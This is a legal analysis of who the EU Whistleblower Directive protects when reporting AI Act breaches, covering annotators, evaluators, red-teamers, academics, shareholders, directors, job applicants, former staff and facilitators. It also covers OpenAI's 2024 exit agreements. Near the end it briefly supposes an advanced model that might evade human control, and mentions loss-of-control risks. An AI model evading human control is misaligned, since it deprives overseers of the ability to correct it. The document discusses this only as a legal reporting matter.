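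Data workers' complaints are often about pay, job security and the distressing material they have to view. Kain (2020), in the Italian Labour Law e-Journal, points out that the Directive does not cover breaches of European labour law. NEIWA cites reports about workers' health, safety and working conditions as an example of what the Directive leaves out. So an annotator who reports only that her employer offers no counselling to people who view violent images can't rely on the Directive. She may have other protection. Kain mentions the EU's 1989 directive on safety and health at work, which forbids employers to disadvantage workers for raising safety problems, and a few member states have extended their whistleblower laws to labour law. If the annotator also knows of a breach of the AI Act, she should describe it separately so that the employer can't dismiss the whole report as a complaint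 about working conditions.

### Access to a reporting channel

Article 8(2) lets companies close their internal channels to outsiders, so an annotator at an outsourcing firm with 50 or more workers has a channel at that firm, but not necessarily at the client. A report to her employer about the client seems to count as an internal report, since Article 5(4) requires only communication "within a legal entity". The report may achieve little, because the outsourcing firm can't fix the client's model and has good reason not to accuse its main customer. A freelancer may have no internal channel.

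The recitals go further, though they can't make any of this compulsory. Under recital 55, channels should also take reports from suppliers "to any extent possible", and recital 59 suggests that companies explain their procedures on their websites, where business partners can find them. OpenAI's public form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, takes requests for model documentation and complaints about the company's copyright commitments under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It refers people with security concerns to a separate vulnerability disclosure policy. A contractor who submits a concern through such a form can't be sure that it counts as an internal report under the Directive.

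If a lab's internal reporting channel is closed to a freelancer, she can still go straight to an authority in most member states. But some member states wrongly require people to report internally first, which she can't do. She could argue that this requirement doesn't apply to people without a channel. Recital 51 of the directive supports her argument, because it protects external reports where a company has no internal channel. Before reporting, she should check the lab's website to see whether the channel is open to her, rather than ask the lab, which would reveal that she may be planning to report.

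The European Commission also found that some member states do not explicitly protect people who report to EU institutions. This is a serious gap for anyone who reports to the AI Office. Also sending the report to a national authority may help, even if that authority has no power over general-purpose models, because Article 11(6) requires it to forward the report to the competent one.

The Commission's FAQ on the AI Office's whistleblower tool is less precise than the Directive about who may use it. The version quoted by Creatives Unite mentions self-employed collaborators but not suppliers' staff or volunteers, while AIWI includes suppliers. An annotator need not worry much about this, because the FAQ does not determine who is legally protected.

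### Outside evaluators

Some organisations specialise in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Their findings can bear directly on the duties of companies that provide the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), these duties include evaluating their models and reducing systemic risks. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives substantial help with writing malware, and the lab then tells the AI Office that outside testers found nothing of concern. The evaluator may be one of the few people outside the lab who know this is false.

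An outside evaluator is a worker at her evaluation organisation. If the lab has hired the organisation, she also works under the direction of one of the lab's contractors. If the organisation tests the model for free, it may not be a contractor in the ordinary sense, but she is still a worker and still in contact with the lab. Her claim to protection is weakest if the organisation bought access like any other customer and the lab never knew about the test.

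Evaluation organisations normally send their findings to the lab. Because those findings come from the organisation, they do not make the individual evaluator a reporting person. To become one, an evaluator who believes the lab is hiding a breach has to report it herself. Her confidentiality agreement does not prevent a report that meets the Directive's conditions.

The lab could then cut off the organisation's access, and the organisation might dismiss her to regain it. That dismissal would be retaliation even though her employer had nothing to do with the breach. The organisation's own loss of access falls under a separate rule on connected entities.

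*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that AI whistleblower laws cover outside organisations that assess critical risks, along with their employees. The guide is mainly about the United States, where it notes that volunteers often have no protection. The Directive does better, since it already covers evaluators' employees and names volunteers among the people it protects.

### Unpaid red-teamers and bug hunters

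A red-teamer attacks a model to find out how it fails. Labs employ some red-teamers and recruit others from outside, sometimes without pay. Article 4(1)(c) covers "volunteers" but does not define the term, and some authorities in NEIWA have asked for guidance on its meaning.

Recital 40 helps indicate who counts as a volunteer. It describes retaliation against volunteers as no longer using their services or giving them a bad reference, which assumes that an organisation was using their services to begin with. A lab that picks a biologist, gives her an unreleased model and asks her to look for dangerous answers is using her services. Someone who spends a weekend tricking a public chatbot and posts the results is not volunteering for the company in that sense, even if its engineers read the post.

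The biologist is not excluded even if she has a university salary and does not need the lab's goodwill. National law may be a bigger problem for her, since several member states left volunteers out. A real fee might therefore improve her position, because it would let her argue that she is self-employed. The Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) reports that no member state fully complied with the Directive in April 2026, and that the Commission had not yet taken enforcement action over the content of the national laws.

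Bug-bounty programmes pay outsiders who find security flaws. Someone who earns a living from these rewards is self-employed and deals with the company through its programme and security team. The company could retaliate by withholding a reward or banning her. A hobbyist who submits a single flaw has a weaker claim to protection. She could argue that she is a volunteer because the company invited and used her help, but a judge might see her as a customer who reported a fault.

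Both of them have to be careful how they report. A single security flaw is not necessarily a breach of the AI Act, though a lab that leaves a serious flaw open for months may be failing to provide adequate cybersecurity. Security researchers customarily tell the company, wait for a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publish. This fits badly with the Directive, because under Article 15 telling only the company first is normally not enough to protect someone who publishes. A bug hunter who believes that the flaw amounts to a breach should report it to an authority on the day she tells the company, so that the authority's time to respond starts running too.

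A programme's rules normally state which systems participants may test. Under Article 21(3), a reporting person is not liable for how she obtained information unless she committed a "self-standing criminal offence". The European Commission takes this to mean an offence that is unrelated to the report or not necessary for revealing the breach. On that view, a researcher who had to go slightly beyond those rules to confirm a breach might escape liability. She cannot be sure of this, because roughly half of the member states transposed the provision incorrectly, mostly by dropping "self-standing", and NEIWA describes the law on this point as uncertain.

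### Engineers who build on another company's model

A company that sells a legal research assistant built on another developer's model is a downstream provider under the AI Act. Its engineers work with the model every day and can notice that the developer has hidden a serious incident or supplied false documentation.

An engineer at the legal research company is a worker there, so the only question is whether she is in contact with the model's developer through her work. Article 4(1)(d) doesn't cover her, because her employer is the developer's customer and not its supplier. But Article 5(2) is not limited to suppliers, and recital 59 lists distributors and business partners among those who come into contact with a company through their work. If she discusses faults with the developer's support staff, she clearly meets the condition. If her employer just pays for access by credit card and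 she has never communicated with the developer, her best argument for contact is the contract between the two companies.

When someone who works for another company reports an AI developer, her own employer is the most likely to retaliate. A small company that depends on one model may fear losing access to it, or losing a discount, if the developer learns who made the report.

The company can also complain in its own name. On 31 July 2026 the European Commission published a complaint form for downstream providers who believe a model's developer has infringed Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. The company has to identify itself, explain why it qualifies to complain and give its reasons. An engineer who wants to remain anonymous should use the whistleblower tool instead. If she drafts the complaint and her employer signs it, she may have trouble proving later that she reported anything herself,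 so she should keep a record of having raised the breach internally.

### Academics with and without an agreement

A university computer scientist studies a public chatbot and finds that it breaks the AI Act's transparency rules. She acquired the information through her work, since research is her job. Although the chatbot is public, the exclusion of fully public information does not cover her finding, at least until she publishes it. She might face retaliation if the chatbot's developer funds her department.

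An academic who has only public access to a company's model may not meet the requirement of contact with the organisation. Lab staff who test a competitor's public model face the same doubt. For the academic, the narrower reading, that using a product does not count as contact, seems better. Otherwise she would be in contact with the maker of every program on her computer, and the condition would exclude hardly anyone. Recital 37's call for broad protection concerns people with privileged access to information, and she has the same access as everyone else. She would be safer assuming that the Directive does not cover her.

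Under a research-access agreement, a lab might give a university team an unreleased model, a version of a model with fewer safeguards, or internal data. The team then deals with the lab through its work and sees things the public can't. The lab can also harm the researchers by ending access halfway through a project, refusing to approve a paper or excluding them from later programmes. A salaried researcher is a worker at her university, and a doctoral student on a stipend can rely on the Directive's open list of protected people if she doesn't qualify as a worker or trainee. There is little reason to treat these researchers differently from evaluators, who do much the same work for a different kind of employer.

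The case is less clear if the agreement gives the researcher only free use of a public model. The lab could object that any paying customer might have made the same discovery. But the Directive does not require information to come from a confidential source. If her project depends on the free access and the lab can withdraw it, she is in contact with the lab through her work and could suffer retaliation. Protection should therefore depend on whether she has a working relationship with the lab, even if it showed her nothing secret. Her claim would be weakest if she got free credits by filling in an automatic form and had no further dealings with the lab. She should still be protected under this test, but a court might well disagree.

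Academics face a further risk because publishing is part of their job. A paper that reveals a breach is a public disclosure, so the researcher normally has to report to an authority first and give it time to act. Article 21 of the Directive can override a clause in her agreement that lets the lab block publication, but only if the disclosure meets these conditions. It is safer for her to send her finding to the AI Office before she submits the paper to a journal or posts a draft online.

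### Ordinary users

Ordinary users count as bystanders under recital 36, so the Directive does not protect them, but they can still complain. In the European Commission's complaints tool, they name the country where the incident occurred and describe it in detail. With the complainant's consent, the AI Office may pass the case to a national authority. Latvijas Banka says the tool mainly covers AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. A user can therefore use it to complain about a chatbot from the company that trained its model, but often has to go to a national authority about a smaller company's product.

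The complaints tool doesn't cover Articles 53 to 55, so an academic with only public access can't use it to report that a developer has published a false summary of its training data, which concerns Article 53. She can't use the form for downstream providers either, and it is doubtful whether she is "professionally connected" to the developer. She can still write to the AI Office, but she has no clear right to use any of its three forms or to be protected if her university objects.

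A person who would otherwise be a bystander may qualify as a reporting person if her employer uses AI on her, even if she has no other connection with AI. Suppose a call centre uses software that infers its employees' emotions from their voices, a practice that Article 5 of the AI Act generally prohibits in the workplace. An employee who reports the call centre meets the Directive's test just as an employee reporting any other breach would.

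## Shareholders, directors, job applicants and former staff

The Directive also covers shareholders, board members, job applicants and former staff, even though they are not current employees of the company they report. The company can still hurt them by cancelling their equity, giving them a bad reference or blacklisting them in the industry. But they have to show that their information came from work, which is usually obvious for an employee.

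### Shareholders

Article 4(1)(c) of the EU Directive covers "shareholders" and sets no minimum holding. AI companies now have many more shareholders because Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has gone public. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in an offering that closed on 20 November, and the shares now trade on Nasdaq (Anthropic, 2026).

Suppose a dentist in Lyon owns ten shares in a listed AI developer. She compares the company's filings with its summary of its training data and concludes that the summary is false. Article 4(1) covers the people it lists, including shareholders, only if they acquired their information in a work-related context, and she learned nothing about the company through her work as a dentist.

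A court would most likely treat the dentist as a bystander. A listed company has no power over her through her work, can't take her shares away and probably doesn't know she has them. She could argue that if shareholders also had to meet the usual condition, lawmakers had no reason to name them, since most shareholders do no work for the company. Recital 37 would help her, because it calls for covering people connected "in a broad sense" to the organisation. But even if she is left out, naming shareholders helps a founder who has given up her post but still sees the accounts, or an investor whom the managers brief in private.

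A shareholder's protection doesn't depend on how many votes she has. According to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026), seven people control 50.1 percent of the votes at Anthropic through a company that holds a single special share, so public investors can't outvote them. An investor with no votes could still qualify for protection if the company gives her inside information and can harm her for using it.

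For example, a former engineer invests €50,000 in a Paris start-up, advises the founder on hiring and receives confidential monthly updates. One shows that the start-up is training its model on patients' records without a legal basis. If she reports this, the founder could shut her out of the next funding round or warn other founders about her. Recital 39 of the Directive mentions retaliation against shareholders "in financial terms", as well as blacklisting and damage to their reputation. She has a good claim because advising start-ups is part of her work. If she had only invested and read the updates, the start-up could argue that she was managing her savings rather than working.

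### Investment funds and staff with equity

Many shareholders are companies or investment funds, which cannot be reporting persons because they are not natural persons. For example, Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

A partner at an investment fund can be a whistleblower. Suppose she monitors the fund's investment in a Berlin AI company and reports that the company hid a serious incident from the authorities, which she learned from its confidential papers. She got the information through her work, which also brings her into contact with the company. The company might demand that the fund replace her, but her own partners may pose the greater risk to her, since a scandal would reduce the value of their investment. If they force her out because of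 her report, that is retaliation, even though the fund committed no breach. If the company excludes the fund from its next funding round, the fund has to rely on the separate rule for connected organisations.

Employees of AI companies often own shares. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its employees and investors together held around 47 percent of the company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The Directive covers an employee with shares both as a worker and as a shareholder. Her status as a shareholder adds little protection while she works there, but the company can still harm her through her shares long after she resigns.

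In *‘I’m just stuck’*, Roytburg (2026) interviewed Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares. He can't sell them until the company has gone public and a further waiting period has passed. Ho was not reporting a breach, but his situation shows how a company could threaten a former employee who was. Without cancelling her shares, it could exclude her from a tender offer, a sale in which a private company lets staff turn some of their shares into cash. If it did so because she had reported a breach, this would be a "financial loss" under Article 19. An option to buy shares does not yet make her a shareholder, but she can rely on her status as a former employee.

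### Directors

Article 4(1)(c) also covers members of a company's "administrative, management or supervisory body", and expressly includes non-executive members, who sit on the board without running the company. One example is Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic says the trust that helps govern it appointed him to its board. Such directors have other careers and may not mind losing a board fee, but they could lose seats on other boards if they become known for reporting companies to regulators.

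Directors normally owe the company loyalty and secrecy, and company law expects them to deal with problems inside the boardroom. *Clash of Cultures* (Schmolke, 2025) examines the tension between these principles and the Directive. The Directive is clear on secrecy, because the rule that overrides confidentiality agreements also overrides a director's duty of confidentiality, on the same conditions.

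How a director should report internally is less clear. If she raises the breach at a board meeting, the company could argue that this was ordinary board business and not a report through its channel. It could argue the same about the security engineer's Friday list. A director who expects trouble should therefore also write to the authority.

In many countries shareholders can remove a director without giving a reason. If they do so a month after she reports a breach, the usual presumption of retaliation applies, but their motives may be hard to establish because thousands of them may have voted without recording why. A court may find it easier to award her compensation than to reinstate her against the shareholders' wishes.

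Reporting a breach also doesn't excuse a director's own part in it. If she signed false safety documentation and later reported it, the company can't punish her for reporting it, but ordinary law still governs her liability for signing it (Article 21(4)).

### The bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both have an unusual body above or beside the company's board, and the Directive's authors probably didn't have either in mind.

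The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company OpenAI Group PBC. This control comes from a special Class N share, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a commentary by Bracy and Orson Aguilar (2026). The share gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over safety and security decisions. The Foundation could sell its separate 26 percent equity stake and keep control. OpenAI was still private in July 2026 and was considering a listing as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026).

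Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, two bank executives whose appointments the Foundation announced in July 2026, joined both boards, so they belong to a body that Article 4(1)(c) plainly covers. An agreement with California's attorney general bars Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, from sitting on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and that committee in 2026, but the Foundation describes him as only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

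Kolter and Christiano are well placed to learn of a breach. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, their committee can in effect stop the company from releasing a model. Article 4(1)(c) refers to the bodies of an "undertaking", which in EU law usually means an entity engaged in economic activity, and a charity may not be one. In a 2006 state aid case, *Cassa di Risparmio di Firenze*, the Court of Justice held that owning shares in a company does not by itself make a foundation an undertaking, but that a foundation takes part in the company's economic activity if it controls the company and involves itself in its management. A committee that can halt a product launch seems to do that. If a court disagreed, both men could rely on the Directive's open list of protected people, because their work gives them privileged access to information and recital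 37 makes it irrelevant whether they are paid.

Anthropic has a different arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body of five trustees that can elect and remove some of the company's directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the Trust elected four of the seven directors shortly before the company went public, though one of those seats was vacant. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that under the structure in the offering documents, the Trust would still choose most of the board, while the founders would have the majority on general shareholder matters.

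The directors whom the Trust elects are ordinary board members. The trustees, such as the former US central banker Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic has announced, are not on the board. They could argue that the Trust is a supervisory body of the company because it elects directors and advises the company's leaders, although it does not supervise the company day to day as a German supervisory board does.

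The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might also be shareholders. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the trustees hold the special Class T shares, while Anthropic says the Trust holds them. At common law a trust is usually not a legal person and its trustees own its property, which would suggest that the trustees are the shareholders. But this is uncertain because the trust agreement is not public.

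Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so it can't punish them through their shares. But they serve one-year terms, and Anthropic says the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. A trustee who reported a breach could lose her place and have her reputation damaged. Her claim to protection is probably stronger than that of an outside investor with a million dollars in shares, because she learns about the company by working with it.

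Whether the law of any EU country applies to directors and trustees who do this work in California is a separate question.

### Job applicants

Article 4(3) covers people whose "work-based relationship is yet to begin" if they acquired the information during recruitment or other pre-contractual negotiations. An applicant who learns of a breach from her interviewer meets this condition, but one who read about it on a forum before applying does not.

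The better reading of the Directive is that rejected applicants keep their protection, although "yet to begin", read literally, might exclude them because their work never begins. If it did, a company could end an applicant's protection by rejecting her, which is the obvious way to punish her. Recital 39 also refers simply to "candidates for employment" and mentions bad references and blacklisting, which matter most to people who have to look for work elsewhere.

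Article 19 doesn't list a refusal to hire, but it prohibits "any form of retaliation" and mentions unfair treatment. If a company rejects an applicant after she reports a breach, it has to prove it had a proper reason, such as a stronger candidate. If it rejected her before she reported anything, the rejection can't be retaliation, although a later call warning another employer about her could be.

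For example, an AI lab in Paris might pay a job finalist to spend a trial week working with its engineers. During that week, she finds that the lab has copied customers' conversations onto an unprotected server. She may already be a worker because she follows instructions and receives pay, though the lab could argue that a week's work is too marginal to count. She is protected either way, because the trial is part of the recruitment process.

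Her status affects where she can report, because Article 8(2), which governs access to internal channels, does not mention applicants. If she is unsure whether she counts as a worker, she should report to an authority. If the lab then claims her trial went badly, the engineers' written comments from the first two days will be important evidence.

**A candidate who sees an unreleased model.** A researcher interviewing at a lab signs a confidentiality agreement and sees its next model. Her interviewer, who works on the launch, says the lab will release the model in the EU next month without the evaluations that the AI Act requires for the most advanced models. The breach hasn't happened yet, but it is likely enough that she can report it despite the confidentiality agreement. If the interviewer had said only that the model was frighteningly capable and the lab had no plans to release it, she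 would probably have no breach to report.

A job applicant who reports a concern about a model she saw during recruitment may be easy to identify if only three candidates saw it. Few companies train the most advanced models, so a handful of phone calls could keep her from getting a job in much of the field. Article 19 prohibits blacklisting under a formal or informal industry-wide agreement. A single call between recruiters may not amount to such an agreement, but it could still damage her reputation, which the article also prohibits. Proving that the call took place would be harder, since she has to show that she suffered a detriment before a court will presume it was retaliation for her report.

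**A founder in acquisition talks.** The founder of a small company in Amsterdam is negotiating its sale to a large AI developer. During the talks, the developer's lawyers reveal that the developer has given the AI Office false information. If the founder would join the developer after the sale, the talks concern future work, and Article 4(3) covers her. If she would sell her shares and leave, the developer could argue that no work-based relationship was going to begin.

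In that case she can rely on her existing position. She runs her own company, she learned of the breach while doing so, and her work brought her into contact with the developer. The developer could retaliate by abandoning the purchase or lowering its price. It would have to show that it had another reason for doing so, but buyers often find one when they examine a company's accounts. A buyer's employee who discovers a breach at the company for sale is also protected, since she is a worker in contact with another organisation.

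### Former staff

Article 4(2) covers people who report information they acquired "in a work-based relationship which has since ended". It sets no time limit, so an engineer who left an AI company five years ago can report what she saw there, whether she resigned or the company dismissed her.

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, so skipping a safety test in 2023 would not have breached them, though it may have breached an older law. Evidence from that long ago may also be gone, and national law may limit how long a whistleblower has to bring a claim after the company retaliates.

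She must also have acquired the information while she worked there. Suppose she left in January 2026, and a former colleague tells her in October that the company has begun falsifying its test results. Her protection is doubtful, because she learned this after her work-based relationship had ended, even though she heard it through a friendship made at work. She could cite the reference to "past work activities" in Article 5(9), but that covers information people acquire through those activities. The colleague should report it himself, and she may be able to help him as a facilitator.

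Her position is better if she already knew some of the facts. If she saw falsified results before she left and her colleague tells her that the practice has continued, she can report what she saw and her suspicion that it never stopped, but she should keep the two separate in her report. If she now works for an organisation that evaluates the company's models, and her colleague gives her the information at a meeting about an evaluation, she has acquired it through her new job.

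A company can still retaliate against someone who has left by giving a new employer a bad reference, suing her for breach of confidence or trying to take away her equity. Article 23 requires member states to penalise anyone who brings vexatious proceedings against a whistleblower. The best-known case at an AI company involved equity.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* on the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. According to her report, quoted on the software developer Willison's blog, it banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity, meaning the shares they had already earned.

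Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he stood to lose nearly $2 million. He estimated that the equity was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

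In a response quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He added that the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Documents leaked a few days later cast doubt on his claim that he had not known. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that made the threat possible. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the ban on criticism. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for this change and say that the law offered little protection.

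On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Time reported that eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and that six remained anonymous. The thirteen warned of risks ranging from manipulation and misinformation to a loss of control of AI systems that could result in human extinction. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of these risks were "not yet regulated".

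The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to stop using vested equity to punish it. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and protection for people who went public after that process failed.

### The same facts in Dublin after August 2026

Suppose a researcher leaves the Irish subsidiary of an American AI developer in September 2026, and the company gives her an exit agreement like the one OpenAI used in 2024. The Directive covers her as a former worker, but how much it helps her depends on whether she has a breach to report.

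If she has reported nothing and refuses to sign because she wants to be free to criticise the company, the Directive does little to protect her equity. Retaliation has to be "prompted by" a report or a public disclosure, and a company that takes back the shares of everyone who refuses to sign is punishing the refusal. She would have to argue instead that the threat was unlawful under national employment or contract law. This was essentially Kokotajlo's position, so the Directive would probably not have spared him the choice between signing and risking his equity.

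The company might still face a penalty for the agreement, though a fine would not return her shares. Article 23(1)(a) requires penalties for anyone who hinders or attempts to hinder reporting. A lifelong ban on disclosing information, with no exception for reports to the authorities and a threat of losing $2 million, looks like such an attempt.

Her position is much stronger if she signs, keeps her equity and later reports a breach to the AI Office. The agreement can't waive her rights under the Directive or make her liable for the report, so she can take the money and still report. If the company then cancels her shares, it must prove it had another reason. The result would be similar if she reported the breach before resigning and the company then gave her harsher terms than other leavers.

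The Directive overrides the ban on criticism only for reports of breaches. The ban could still apply to everything else, such as an interview in which she calls the company reckless. Her shares also probably come from the American parent, under an agreement governed by American law, so an Irish court would have to decide whether it can apply the Directive's rules to that agreement.

An open letter like the one from 2024 would probably not qualify for protection either. Publishing a letter can be a public disclosure, but this one described general dangers and did not identify a breach. Its signatories would also have had to report to an authority first, unless an exception in Article 15 applied. If a company punished a current employee for signing, she would have to rely on other laws, such as those on freedom of expression or unfair dismissal.

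The AI Act has since brought some of the dangers in the letter within the law. Developers of the most advanced models now have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a recital includes problems of human control among them. So a researcher who knows that her company has never assessed whether its model might evade human control may have a breach to report. If the company did the assessment properly and released the model despite worrying results, she will find it harder to name a rule it broke. If she only believes that nobody should build such a model, she has no breach to report. Sayidali and colleagues favour a bill in the US Senate that would avoid part of this problem by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, whether or not it is illegal.

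Kokotajlo made one specific allegation in June 2024. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he said that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. In Dublin in late 2026, an allegation like this could come much closer to a protected report. Releasing an advanced model in the EU without the required evaluation may breach the AI Act, and a researcher at OpenAI could report Microsoft if he dealt with the company through his work. He would need evidence such as a message from the release team or a missing entry in the test records, not just a general belief among his colleagues. With that evidence, he could go to the AI Office and keep his protection even if Microsoft's denial proved true.

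## Facilitators, colleagues, relatives and connected organisations

The former AI engineer who hears about a new breach from an old colleague may be better protected if she helps him report it than if she reports it herself. Article 4(4) of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive extends protection to people and bodies that have reported nothing themselves:

- facilitators, who help someone report,
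- third persons connected with the reporting person, such as colleagues or relatives, if they could suffer work-related retaliation, and
- legal entities that the reporting person owns, works for or otherwise has a work-related connection with.

Facilitators, colleagues, relatives and connected organisations receive the measures in Chapter VI of the Directive "where relevant". That chapter bans retaliation against them and gives them access to advice, interim relief and full compensation. On a literal reading, connected organisations include the AI company that committed the breach, since the reporter works for it. The words "where relevant" give courts some room to avoid absurd results like this.

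Helpers and relatives may find it harder than the reporter to prove retaliation in court. Article 21(5) requires a court to presume that a detriment was retaliation, but it mentions only a detriment "suffered by the reporting person". A helper could argue that Article 4(4) extends all of Chapter VI to her, and that Article 21(1) includes this presumption among the measures for everyone in Article 4. The company would reply that the neighbouring paragraphs refer to "persons referred to in Article 4", so lawmakers must have chosen the narrower wording on purpose. Both readings are plausible, so it would be safer for a helper to keep evidence linking the detriment to the report, in case she has to prove that link herself.

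The duty to keep the reporter's identity secret is in Chapter V, so Article 4(4) does not extend it to helpers. But Article 9 requires internal channels to protect the identity of third parties named in a report, and under recital 76, authorities should do the same for witnesses and colleagues. Leaving a helper's name out of the report is still safer if the authority doesn't need it.

### Who counts as a facilitator

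Article 5(8) defines a facilitator as a natural person who helps a reporting person with the reporting process in a work-related context, and whose help "should be confidential".

Helping with the reporting process includes collecting records, translating a draft and working out which article of the AI Act the company is breaking. Lending the reporter money after her dismissal probably doesn't count.

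The work-related context is harder to apply to helpers, because Article 5(9) defines it for people who acquire information on breaches, and a helper may know only what the reporter tells her. Recital 41, in the Directive's preamble, refers to facilitators, colleagues and relatives who have a work-related connection with the reporter's employer, customer or recipient of services. Colleagues have such a connection, but an outside adviser may not.

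Confidential help probably means help that the facilitator and the reporter treat as private. It can't mean help that the company never discovers, because the facilitator would then lose protection just when she needed it. The European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024) found that several member states had left confidentiality out of their definitions of a facilitator. It warned that facilitators could then be confused with the recipients of public disclosures.

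That confusion could also hurt the reporter. Recital 45 mentions trade unions and civil society organisations, along with the media, as possible recipients of a public disclosure. If an engineer sends internal documents to a support group that hasn't agreed to keep them confidential, her employer could argue that she has gone public and must meet the strict conditions of Article 15. She should get that agreement in writing before she sends the documents.

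Some national laws don't protect facilitators at all. According to the Government Accountability Project's *Raising the Floor*, about 70 percent of member states protected facilitators at the end of 2025.

### Colleagues, union representatives, lawyers and journalists

Suppose the security engineer from the earlier example wants to report that hundreds of accounts can download her company's model weights, and she asks a colleague in the infrastructure team to export the access records. The colleague is clearly a facilitator, because she works at the same company and quietly helps document the breach.

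The colleague's main risk comes from exporting the records. Article 21(3) excuses only reporting persons for how they obtained information. Article 21(7) protects everyone in Article 4 from liability "as a result of reports", but the company could say that it is suing her over the export, not the report. The European Commission also found that most member states had narrowed the immunity in Article 21(7), for instance by excluding facilitators or third persons. The engineer should therefore export the records herself if she has access to them. If she does not, the colleague could sign the report too, which would make her a reporting person.

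The text better supports protecting union and works-council representatives. Recital 41 calls for protecting representatives who report as workers and those who have "provided advice and support" to a reporting person, in addition to the protection they have under other laws. The recital does not require the representative to work at the company. A union official who helps an annotator at a data-labelling firm write to the AI Office therefore has a good claim if the firm retaliates against the official. Some stakeholders told the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, that involving unions and civil society can make reporting systems more effective and credible.

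A lawyer whom the engineer hires also seems to fit the definition, because he is a natural person who helps with the report and has a duty of confidentiality. But he may not have a work-related connection with the AI company. He clearly has one if the company is also a client of his firm and threatens to take its business elsewhere unless he stops representing the engineer. If he has never dealt with the company, he would have to argue that his own legal work is enough.

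The Government Accountability Project reads recital 89 as protecting people who give legal assistance, but it also lists Greece's protection of the whistleblower's lawyer among the national rules that go beyond the Directive, which implies that the Directive itself doesn't protect the lawyer. The second reading seems closer to the text, since recital 89 concerns advice from civil society organisations. Because the Directive leaves legal professional privilege intact, a lawyer is the safest person to show confidential documents to, but a company's own lawyer can't rely on the Directive to reveal the legal advice she gave it.

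A journalist is usually the recipient of a disclosure, not a facilitator, because her job is to publish what the engineer tells her. She may keep her source's name secret, but the story is public. Recital 46 concerns protecting whistleblowers as journalists' sources, and a journalist whom an AI company sues or shuts out of its events must rely mainly on press freedom law. She might count as a facilitator if she put the story aside and privately helped the engineer write to the AI Office, but few journalists would do that.

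### Support groups and their advisers

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) helps insiders directly and through networks of experts. An AIWI adviser who helps the engineer draft her report meets most of the definition of a facilitator. Helping whistleblowers is his job, so he could argue that he acts in a work-related context. But a court that followed recital 41 would also ask what connection he has to the AI company.

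The strength of the claim to protection will vary from one adviser to another. If an adviser used to work at the company and still holds its shares, the company can hurt him by excluding him from a share sale. If he is a professor in the network of outside experts and his laboratory depends on the company's grants, the company can end them. An adviser who has never worked in the industry and doesn't want to has a weaker claim, but he also has less to lose.

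AIWI can't be a facilitator because it is not a natural person. It could claim to be a connected legal entity, but the engineer doesn't own it or work for it, and asking it for advice is hardly a work-related connection. Under Recital 89, member states should ensure that civil society organisations which, like AIWI, give reporters confidential advice do not suffer retaliation, such as blacklisting or restricted access to funding. But no article of the Directive contains such a rule, and a recital can't create one.

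The Government Accountability Project nevertheless reads the Directive as covering civil society organisations that act as facilitators. That is hard to reconcile with the Directive's definition of a facilitator as a "natural person". National law can go further, as French law does by covering non-profit bodies. Where it does not, if an AI company persuades a foundation to stop funding a support group because the group helped a whistleblower, an adviser who loses his job as a result may have a claim under the Directive, but the group does not.

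A national law that covers support groups may not protect all of their work. AIWI, for example, also comments on proposed regulation, and a donor who withdrew funding because of that work would not be retaliating for anyone's report.

### Colleagues and relatives who did not help

Article 4(4)(b) protects connected third persons even if they didn't help with the report or know about it, because a company can punish a reporter through people close to her.

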